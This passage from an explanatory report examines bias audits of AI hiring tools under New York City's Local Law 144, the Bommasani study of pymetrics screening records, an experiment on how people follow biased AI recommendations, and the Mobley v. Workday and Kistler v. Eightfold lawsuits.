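When too few historical records exist, an auditor can use *test data*, which means any other data. The city sets no standards for test data and only requires the auditor to explain why historical data were unavailable and where the test data came from. Of the 44 reports, 33 used historical data and seven used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the data source in the other four.

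Some auditors used Python's random-number generator to generate scores for imaginary applicants. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so with enough imaginary applicants the impact ratios will be close to 1. Any tool would get the same result, including one that rejected every woman. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

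An auditor could create test data by running pairs of résumés, identical except for the name, through the vendor's actual screener and prompt to measure whether the name changes the score. Historical data cannot isolate this effect, because real applicants differ in more than their names. An employer with enough historical records could not replace the required calculation with this experiment, but its auditor could add it.

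Gerchick and colleagues also found problems in the reported numbers. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate as the rules require. Some selection rates did not match the counts in the same table. For two tools that looked for plagiarism and suspicious images in coding tests, being "selected" meant being flagged for possible cheating, so a high selection rate was bad for applicants.

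### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The auditor must publish the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the calculations. The city does not allow auditors to infer race or sex from names or other data.

The missing applicants could change the results a great deal. To show how much, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest rates that each group could have. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate lies between

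s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Both figures are calculated as if all the unknown applicants belonged to this group. The lower figure applies if the tool rejected them all, and the higher figure applies if it selected them all. Dividing each figure by the highest reported selection rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 100 of the 200 applicants known to be Hispanic, the race of another 100 applicants is unknown, and the most-selected group has a rate of 0.55. The audit reports a ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.55 = 0.91. The possible range is

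lowest: (100 ÷ 300) ÷ 0.55 = 0.61

highest: (200 ÷ 300) ÷ 0.55 = 1.21

The tool clearly fails the four-fifths rule at the low end of the range, but Hispanic applicants have the highest rate of any group at the high end. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8.

The 70% figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is very unlikely, so it doesn't show that most of the tools had an adverse impact. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%. In the example, if Hispanic applicants made up a fifth of those whose race was known, 20 of the 100 unknown applicants would be Hispanic, and the ratio would lie between 0.83 and 0.99.

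Auditors could narrow the range by using the tool's decisions on the 100 applicants of unknown race, which the employer or vendor should already have on record. Suppose the tool selected 45 of them and rejected 55. The worst case for Hispanic applicants is that all 55 rejected applicants were Hispanic and the 45 selected ones were not, which gives (100 ÷ 255) ÷ 0.55 = 0.71. The best case is the reverse, which gives (145 ÷ 245) ÷ 0.55 = 1.08. The city doesn't require auditors to publish this breakdown, though Gerchick and colleagues recommend that they do.

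### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. It may not know about the law, or may still be waiting for an auditor. It may have kept a bad result private, or posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. Outsiders can't count the employers that failed to comply because they can't see which employers the law covered.

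The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge whether the law has reduced discrimination. In 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers had avoided automated tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. The website of such an employer looks the same as the website of one that screens thousands of people with an unaudited tool, because neither shows an audit.

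### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the review found enforcement "ineffective".

City officials had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which itself conducts bias audits, including the HireVue ones with shared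 results. The 17 potential violations could involve fewer than 17 companies, and the city might have cleared some of them after investigating.

The difference is probably due largely to how the city did its reviews. The state auditors found that city officials did not use their formal workbook for judging violations and did not consult the city's technology office, although they could have.

The state auditors also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line. Operators misdirected 75% of the calls, so those calls never reached the department. They told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a well-run complaints system would miss many violations, because an applicant who received no notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was used. The city's guidance also asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type,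 which such an applicant would be unlikely to know.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The few complaints and the review of 32 companies are weak evidence that non-compliance was not widespread. All 32 had published an audit, so the review could not show how many other companies should have published one but did not.

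The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, train staff, consult the technology office and watch demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had reported, or to investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had found, though it said it might look into some of them.

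Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the state auditors concluded that the department may act without a complaint. The law's text supports the state auditors at least in part, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court over any violation and does not mention complaints.

The city does not seem to have announced a major enforcement case or changed the audit rules in 2026. An August briefing from Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's review as the main development under the law. The city's rules page, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, lists the version that took effect in July 2023. A separate measure, New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

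Enforcement could still increase. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, had made enforcing existing laws part of the city's strategy on AI.

### What the published rates can show

Despite these weaknesses, the audits have made some disparities public. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The audits cover tools that vendors sell and employers use, and those based on historical data describe real applicants. Experiments on public models and tests with fictitious applications cannot provide this information. A regulator or an applicant's lawyer who sees a low ratio for a large group has a specific reason to ask for more records.

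The 53% needs careful interpretation because an audit that reports every group contains 23 ratios. In the smaller set of audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 4% of the ratios were 0.8 or lower. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being that low, about 61% of audits would contain at least one. Many of the low ratios may come from very small groups, like the 17 women in the city's example. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men with women overall.

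The published audits may also make hiring tools look better than they are. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8, since an employer with a worse result can decide that its tool is exempt or choose not to publish. Missing demographic data and the median cut-off could raise or lower the figures.

The rates reveal very little about the criteria a screener uses. Suppose one screener rejects applicants without experience in tax filings, and another rejects those with an employment gap. If both advance 48% of men and 47% of women, their audits will look the same, although a payroll clerk might pass one screener and fail the other.

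A penalty for employment gaps, a penalty for women's names and a real difference in qualifications could all produce a low impact ratio for women. To tell these causes apart, an auditor would need each applicant's résumé and result, or would have to submit edited résumés to the screener. The published summary contains only group totals. It also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could have perfect ratios.

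The law allows auditors to go further. With the vendor's cooperation, an auditor could run a factorial experiment on the live screener and publish the results. But the rules require only the rates and ratios, and nearly all the audits Gerchick and colleagues reviewed reported them only for the groups the law lists.

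## Studying the decision records of a screening vendor

New York's bias audits report totals for each group. A vendor's records contain a line for every application, so a researcher with access to them can separate the results by job and follow one applicant from employer to employer. Bommasani and colleagues did this by analysing pymetrics records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

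The pymetrics tool, which was not a language model, scored applicants on 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Applicants who played like the employees got high scores. The models received no names or direct information about race or sex.

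### One average for 1,746 positions

The table shows the results for applicants who gave their race. A position counts as having adverse impact if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
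|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The pooled rates pass the four-fifths rule. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5% ÷ 58.3% = 0.90, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled figures that also raised no concern. But US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, and a pooled rate can hide large differences within jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs:

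| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80% | 50% | 0.63 |
| Finance | 40% | 70% | 0.57 |
| Both jobs pooled | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, one against white applicants and the other against Black applicants, but the pooled figures look perfectly equal.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose the warehouse job advances 80% of applicants in each group and the finance job advances 40%. If 150 white and 50 Black applicants apply for the warehouse job, and 50 white and 150 Black applicants apply for the finance job, the pooled rates are 70% for white applicants and 50% for Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.71, although each job advances both groups at the same rate. New York's worked example merges data from several employers,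 so a vendor's audit there could contain either error.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that they had found roughly the kind of opposite disparities described in the warehouse and finance example. Cancellation seems to be only a small part of the explanation, however, because only four positions in the table had adverse impact on white applicants. The large gaps in 82 positions were more probably obscured by averaging them with hundreds of positions where the gaps were small.

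Bommasani and colleagues calculate that, across those 82 positions, another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants would have passed if the models had recommended them at the same rate as the most-selected group. The average gap was about 29 percentage points.

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, out of 1,746 in total. The positions with significant gaps received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications partly because they were large. They averaged about 490 applications each from Black applicants, while the other tested positions could have averaged at most about a third of that. Gaps are easier to detect when there are more applicants, so some smaller positions may have had equally large gaps that did not reach significance.

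Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms. Without a correction, 136 positions met both conditions for Black applicants. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests and aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the significant results. This reduced the count to 82. The true share of false alarms may be somewhat higher, because each test compares a group with whichever group had the highest rate, and which group that is depends partly on chance.

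The 25.9% is a share of applications, but Stanford HAI's article gives it as a share of Black *applicants*, as does the headline above the report by Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions was higher, at 30.7%.

Adverse impact by sex was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. When the researchers combined race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Comparing more groups may have raised this figure, since the highest of many rates tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

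### Why a model without names produced these gaps

pymetrics tried to remove such differences before it released each model. An earlier audit, which the company funded, examined seven models and confirmed that their training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. That audit and the new results can both be right. A model can select groups equally in a test sample and unequally among the people who later apply, and only records from actual use would reveal the difference.

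The cause is unknown. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk-taking with balloons that can pop, and she notes that someone in poverty may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Pymetrics may also have trained each model on employees who were mostly of one race, but the researchers had no data on this.

The records included the features that pymetrics extracted from the games, so an analyst could in principle have estimated how much each feature affected the score. Bommasani and colleagues did not report such an analysis. Their results show which positions had unequal outcomes, but not the decision criteria that produced them.

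The results also do not show that an employer broke the law. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but an employer may be able to show that its screening method serves a business need. The researchers could not tell whether high scorers did better at work, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with smaller gaps. Many of the positions may also have been outside US law. London was the most common city among applicants, and only 16% were known to live in the United States, though more than half gave no country.

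Race was missing for 59.8% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their results understate the total adverse impact, because complete data would have added affected applicants and let them test more positions. That is plausible for the number of applications affected, but the percentages could be higher or lower with complete data, since people who report their race may differ from those who don't, and some employers did not let pymetrics ask about race.

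### The same applicant, rejected everywhere

Because pymetrics screened for many employers, its records include people who applied to several of them. The researchers call it *systemic rejection* when the models recommend against an applicant for every position she applies to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers compared these rates with an *independence baseline*. If the positions have selection rates s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_k, and each decision is unrelated to the others, the chance of failing at all of them is

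baseline = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

If two positions each rejected 40% of applicants independently, both would reject the same person 16% of the time. If they used the same model on the same pool, the figure would be 40%. At the average pymetrics rejection rate of 41.8%, the baseline for four independent decisions would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the baseline from the positions each person chose. The observed rate of rejection from all of them was significantly above the baseline for every number of applications.

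The figure for ten applications made headlines, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it covers 35,712 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once, so they could not have been rejected repeatedly in these data.

Several features of the system would make its decisions about the same person agree. pymetrics stored each person's results for 12 of the games and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor session could affect many applications. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, though few people applied to two employers that used the same model. Sharing within a single employer may have mattered more, because the 1,746 positions used only about 555 models, and someone who applied for two positions with the same model would get the same score twice. The published figures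 do not separate repeated rejections by the same model from rejections by different models.

### A baseline that ignores applicants' quality

Repeated rejection can exceed this baseline even when employers share nothing. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and every employer independently rejects 10% of the strong ones and 70% of the weak ones. Each employer then rejects 40% overall, and the baseline for four applications is 0.4⁴ = 2.6%. The actual rate is

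½ × 0.1⁴ + ½ × 0.7⁴ = 12.0%.

That is more than four times the baseline, and it comes entirely from employers agreeing about which applicants are weak. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that having no independent measure of applicants' quality affects their finding.

To support their baseline, Bommasani and colleagues applied it to the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large US companies. Kline's team rarely sent the same résumé twice, so Bommasani's team treated résumés as one applicant if they shared a name and the other traits under test. Of the grouped applicants with four applications, 28.9% got no callback, compared with a baseline of 33.3%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were consistent with chance. Bommasani's team concludes that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by one vendor.

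The comparison supports that conclusion less than it appears to. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so their data contain few weak applicants for employers to agree about. Decisions on such résumés should look nearly independent whether or not the employers share software. A better comparison would track real applicants across employers that use different vendors or none.

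The researchers also used the models for an experiment that would be impossible with human recruiters. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 models, which it was able to do for 939 of them. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. In a more realistic version, each applicant applied only to positions linked to her own by shared applicants. She then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation would only have put her in the pool that a recruiter might consider.

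### Whether shared algorithms leave more people without jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that unemployment would not necessarily rise if every employer used the same algorithm. If the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the number of people left without a job is fixed too.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. If both rank them A, B, C, the first firm hires A and the second hires B, so C is left without a job. If the second firm instead ranks them C, B, A, it hires C, and B is left without a job despite being ranked second by both firms. One candidate is jobless in both cases. Under the shared ranking, the second firm hires B even though the first rejected B, because A is no longer available.

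This reply is compatible with the pymetrics results, which concern who passes a screen. pymetrics used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, and with such a cut-off, more people do get no recommendation at all when the models agree. Those people may never reach a recruiter, but the employers still fill their vacancies.

The disagreement is partly about whether passing the screen matters in itself. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, has argued that applicants whom every algorithm screens out have been denied an opportunity. Hedden and Raghavan answer that these applicants did have an opportunity, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the start of the season. They accept that an interview can bring practice or confidence, but think passing a screen is usually worth little to someone who does not get the job.

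The analogy works best when applicants can influence the result. A team misses the playoffs because it lost games, but the payroll clerk might be rejected because a model scored her badly for the line breaks in her PDF, and she would have no way to know. If every employer used that model, they would all repeat the mistake, whereas different models would probably make mistakes about different people. The total number of jobless people would not change, but she would be among them for a bad reason.

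Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the related objection that many different algorithms together contain more information than one. They describe a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms each hire one person. Both firms do better individually by using a shared algorithm that is more accurate than their own, yet the two people they hire can be worse on average than if each firm had used its own. A single system that combined many algorithms could recover the lost information, but they are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm produces all the results.

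### What carries over to résumé screening

The lesson about pooling applies equally here, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average however a screener produces its scores. It applies to experiments as well as audits. Gao and colleagues averaged the effect of names over 6,007 job adverts, so opposite effects in different jobs could have cancelled out. There is some reason to check for this, because the groups GPT-3.5 favoured in Bloomberg's test varied by job.

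The results also fit Gaebler and colleagues' finding that removing names barely changes impact ratios. The games contained much less direct information about race than a résumé does, and large gaps appeared anyway.

The size and direction of those gaps probably do not carry over to language-model screeners. Each pymetrics model was trained on one employer's staff and could reproduce whatever was unusual about them. A language-model screener typically applies one general model to every job and varies the prompt and the job description. Its gaps might be more uniform across positions, or they might follow the wording of adverts, but the pymetrics data cannot be used to find out.

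Repeated rejection could be more or less common with language models. It could be less common because an applicant can rewrite her résumé between applications, whereas her game results stayed fixed for most of a year, and because some models give different answers to the same résumé. But many vendors build on the same few models, and Castleman and colleagues found that even different models often make the same mistakes, which could make repeated rejection more common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency and simulates labour markets in which firms use one model, several models from one company, or models picked at random. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that correlated biases lead to some groups being excluded by all employers more often than others. These studies are experiments on models and do not follow real applicants.

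### How the researchers got the records

pymetrics chose to share its data. Bommasani and colleagues describe themselves as the only group to have independently studied hiring algorithms in use on this scale.

The researchers published their agreement with the company alongside their paper, and it could serve as a template. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could demand the removal of confidential information, but not of findings. It could delay publication by up to another 30 days to file for patents. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have the paper document its efforts. The university had to keep applicants anonymous and could not pass on the data.

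Access ended on December 31, 2025, and the agreement required the university to delete the data within 24 hours of its term ending. Unless the parties extended the agreement, no outsider can now check the published figures against the records. The simulation also depended on the vendor, since pymetrics ran the models itself.

One agreement of this kind may not lead to others. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg asked for comment. The researchers worry that their results will discourage vendors from sharing data or even from asking applicants about race. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

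The agreement also covered only pymetrics's own records, which ended with the company's recommendation. The researchers therefore could not see whom employers interviewed or hired, or check whether "do not recommend" led to a rejection. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the screen and see how they do, which would provide evidence on whether the screener rejects people who would have been good at the job.

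### How closely people follow a recommendation

If recruiters often overruled the software, a gap in its recommendations would matter less. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in an online experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). The 528 participants, all US residents, each saw several sets of five candidates and had four minutes per set to choose three for interview. In each set, two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four with about equally good résumés. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check.

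Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had in fact set how often these favoured each group. The "moderate" levels came from running the résumés through three embedding models, and the "severe" levels recommended both candidates of one group and neither of the other. Since participants had to choose three of the four qualified men, they had to favour one group. These are the results for eight well-paid occupations:

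| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who chose two white candidates and one other |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices matched moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and followed severe bias about nine times out of ten. Results for eight low-paid occupations were similar. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices. When the recommendations were severely biased against white candidates for the well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than they had been without recommendations.

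According to the paper's summary, people favoured the recommended group "up to 90% of the time". In that condition, white candidates got about 63% of the places, not 90%, because a participant who favoured them still chose one other candidate. Their selection rate was about 95%, compared with about 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. Under moderate bias, the ratio was 0.71. Both ratios fail the four-fifths rule, although the same people chose almost evenly without recommendations.

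Participants had four equally good candidates for three places, so they lost nothing by following the recommendations. The experiment therefore does not show that people would choose a weaker candidate over a better one because software recommended it. Wilson and colleagues also recruited members of the public, not professional recruiters, though prior hiring experience did not seem to make a difference. They discarded the 15% of trials in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, and more trials because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526.

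Participants who first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure links between race and status, tended to make less stereotypical choices. Wilson and colleagues report shifts of about 13 points, but no individual comparison was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that such tests would protect applicants.

The experiment suggests that a human reviewer would leave most of a screener's bias uncorrected in close decisions between similar applicants. The pymetrics clients who never looked at low-scoring applicants would have corrected none of it.

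### Records from language-model screeners

No vendor seems to have given independent researchers comparable records from a language-model résumé screener. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), the vendor Eightfold compared its own matching model with several language models, so it had an interest in the result.

The closest records from actual use concern interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and the researchers could also see who started work and who stayed. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers got access through a partnership with the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions. The study has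 the final outcomes that the pymetrics records lacked, but the AI did not decide whom to reject.

A trial now under way, *AI Integration in Hiring*, may come closer. It began in July 2026, runs until the end of May 2027, and is designed to record the scores that both people and AI give each CV, along with interview results and performance after hiring. Those records would still need more detail to support the kind of analysis that Bommasani and colleagues did. A pymetrics model always gave the same score to the same game results. With a language model, researchers would also need the prompt, model version and cut-off behind each decision, because an employer or vendor could change any of them between applicants.

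## What applicants, courts and regulators can find out

pymetrics gave researchers its records by choice. When a vendor or employer refuses, the law may still entitle applicants, courts or regulators to some of the evidence. Who gets which document depends on the law, and very few of the documents show which features of an application changed the score.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that many large employers use to collect and manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers.

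Mobley started with his rejection emails, evidence that any applicant has. Some came within an hour of his application or outside business hours, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a history of the case. The timing suggests software was involved, but not necessarily a model.

The number of rejections is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), Dayton's BIN 1340 reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024: more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. At that rate, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 2,700. But the odds vary widely between jobs and applicants. At one offer per 100 applications, the chance would be 37%.

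Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint against Workday in January 2024. In July, she dismissed the amended complaint's claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency. She let the adverse-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when they delegate screening to its tools.

To win on adverse impact ("disparate impact" in US courts), the plaintiffs must show that a specific employment practice or selection criterion caused a significant disparity. Judge Lin accepted the use of algorithmic screening tools as a specific enough practice for the case to proceed, so the plaintiffs could in principle win without showing what the tools reward or penalise.

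In May 2025, the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, called a *collective*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that this stage requires only a plausible case and leads only to a notice inviting people to join.

The order also describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job advert and the application, compares them, and gives the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out anyone, and that the proposed collective therefore had no members. Judge Lin pointed to the labels and to Workday's marketing, and held that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically.

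The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools integrated pymetrics. Workday's lawyers replied, without offering evidence, that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' products.

In July 2025, the judge extended the collective to applicants screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that Workday had to identify the customers that had switched on its AI features.

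Several rulings in 2026 allowed the case against Workday to continue. In March, Judge Lin held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, not only employees, sue over adverse impact, according to HR Dive. On June 22, she allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, even when the applicant lives outside California.

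The June ruling also let one plaintiff argue that hiring tools can treat medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, as proxies for illness. This is the most specific allegation about decision criteria in these rulings. The payroll clerk's six-month employment gap might be such a pattern if it was due to illness. The judge did not decide whether Workday's tools respond to gaps. The plaintiffs had also added a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and an argument that Workday is liable for screening its own job applicants. The judge dismissed the claim and struck out the argument because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add them.

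Workday then asked for an immediate appeal on the age-law question, but the judge refused, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July. In September, the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action. On November 10, Workday opposed their request and asked the judge to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

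### What the plaintiffs have obtained from Workday

In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. Discovery can give outsiders records that a vendor would never publish. The table shows what it has produced in *Mobley* so far.

| Material | Have the plaintiffs got it? | What it could show about the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A list of Workday's customers | Yes, since October 2025 | Nothing directly, but it shows which employers to ask for records |
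| Workday's curated bias-testing data, code and results | No, they are privileged | Probably little, unless the tests edited individual features |
| Employers' applicant data | Some, but without ages | A lot, if the data link each application to its label |
| Workday's own workforce and federal-contractor reports | The court ordered Workday to produce them in May 2026 | Very little, since they concern groups of people |

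The dispute over Workday's bias tests matters most for auditing. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the tests, because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Favro reports in *AI Governance* that Beeler accepted that the tests had some value as evidence, though they were "not the best evidence" of adverse impact.

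The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising that it tests for bias. Beeler disagreed, because Workday had mentioned the tests publicly but had not relied on their results in court. Judge Lin upheld the decision in June. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, warns that a company that defends itself with favourable results may have to disclose the data behind them.

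The privilege may not cover the raw records. According to a lawyers' account summarised by PYMNTS, Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits. That is consistent with the ruling if the ruling protected how Workday's lawyers selected and analysed those data.

The decision gives vendors a reason to keep their most informative tests private. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to separate tests done for regulators from tests done for legal advice. A vendor could publish the group rates that New York City requires and have its lawyers direct a paired-résumé experiment whose results might never become public.

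The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. Judge Beeler denied the request because Workday's contracts gave it no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of the employers the plaintiffs had approached told them to ask Workday instead, and Beeler encouraged the parties to work out a solution.

The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of the delay. In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin wrote that the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". They had received the customer list in October 2025, and by mid-January they had issued no subpoenas to other companies.

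The missing records are now central to Workday's defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the November filings, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. If Workday describes the evidence correctly, these are serious gaps for an age claim.

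Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This does not show that the features are harmless, because people who joined the case after repeated rejections would report mostly rejections from both groups. A better comparison would follow the same employers before and after they switched a feature on. Still, about four in five of those employers had no disputed feature switched on, so an applicant can't infer from a rejection by a Workday customer that Workday's AI scored her.

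If the plaintiffs obtained résumés, job adverts and match labels for thousands of applications, their expert could estimate which features went with a low label. An experiment in which the expert submitted edited résumés to the screener would be more reliable. Federal rules let a party ask to test an opponent's electronic systems, so a court could in principle allow this, but none of the rulings described here concerns such a request. Courts often keep commercial evidence confidential, so rejected applicants might learn only what appears in a judgment or at trial.

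### Kistler v. Eightfold

Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to obtain the score itself. They sued Eightfold, another vendor, on January 20, 2026. Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* relies on a 1970 federal law that covers credit reports and background checks.

Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges Eightfold collects information about applicants from online sources, including social media, and sells employers tools to rank applicants. The tools allegedly score each applicant's chance of success from 0 to 5, and Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says they also label applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

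If such a score is a *consumer report*, the employer must tell applicants that it will obtain one and must get their written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a description of her rights. She can then dispute inaccurate information, and the reporting agency normally has 30 days to investigate.

An applicant could learn more from the employer's copy of the report than from a request to the consumer reporting agency. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people ask an agency for their file, but it exempts risk scores and other predictors from that disclosure. An applicant who asked Eightfold for her file might therefore receive the data behind her score without the score, while a copy of the full report from the employer should contain both.

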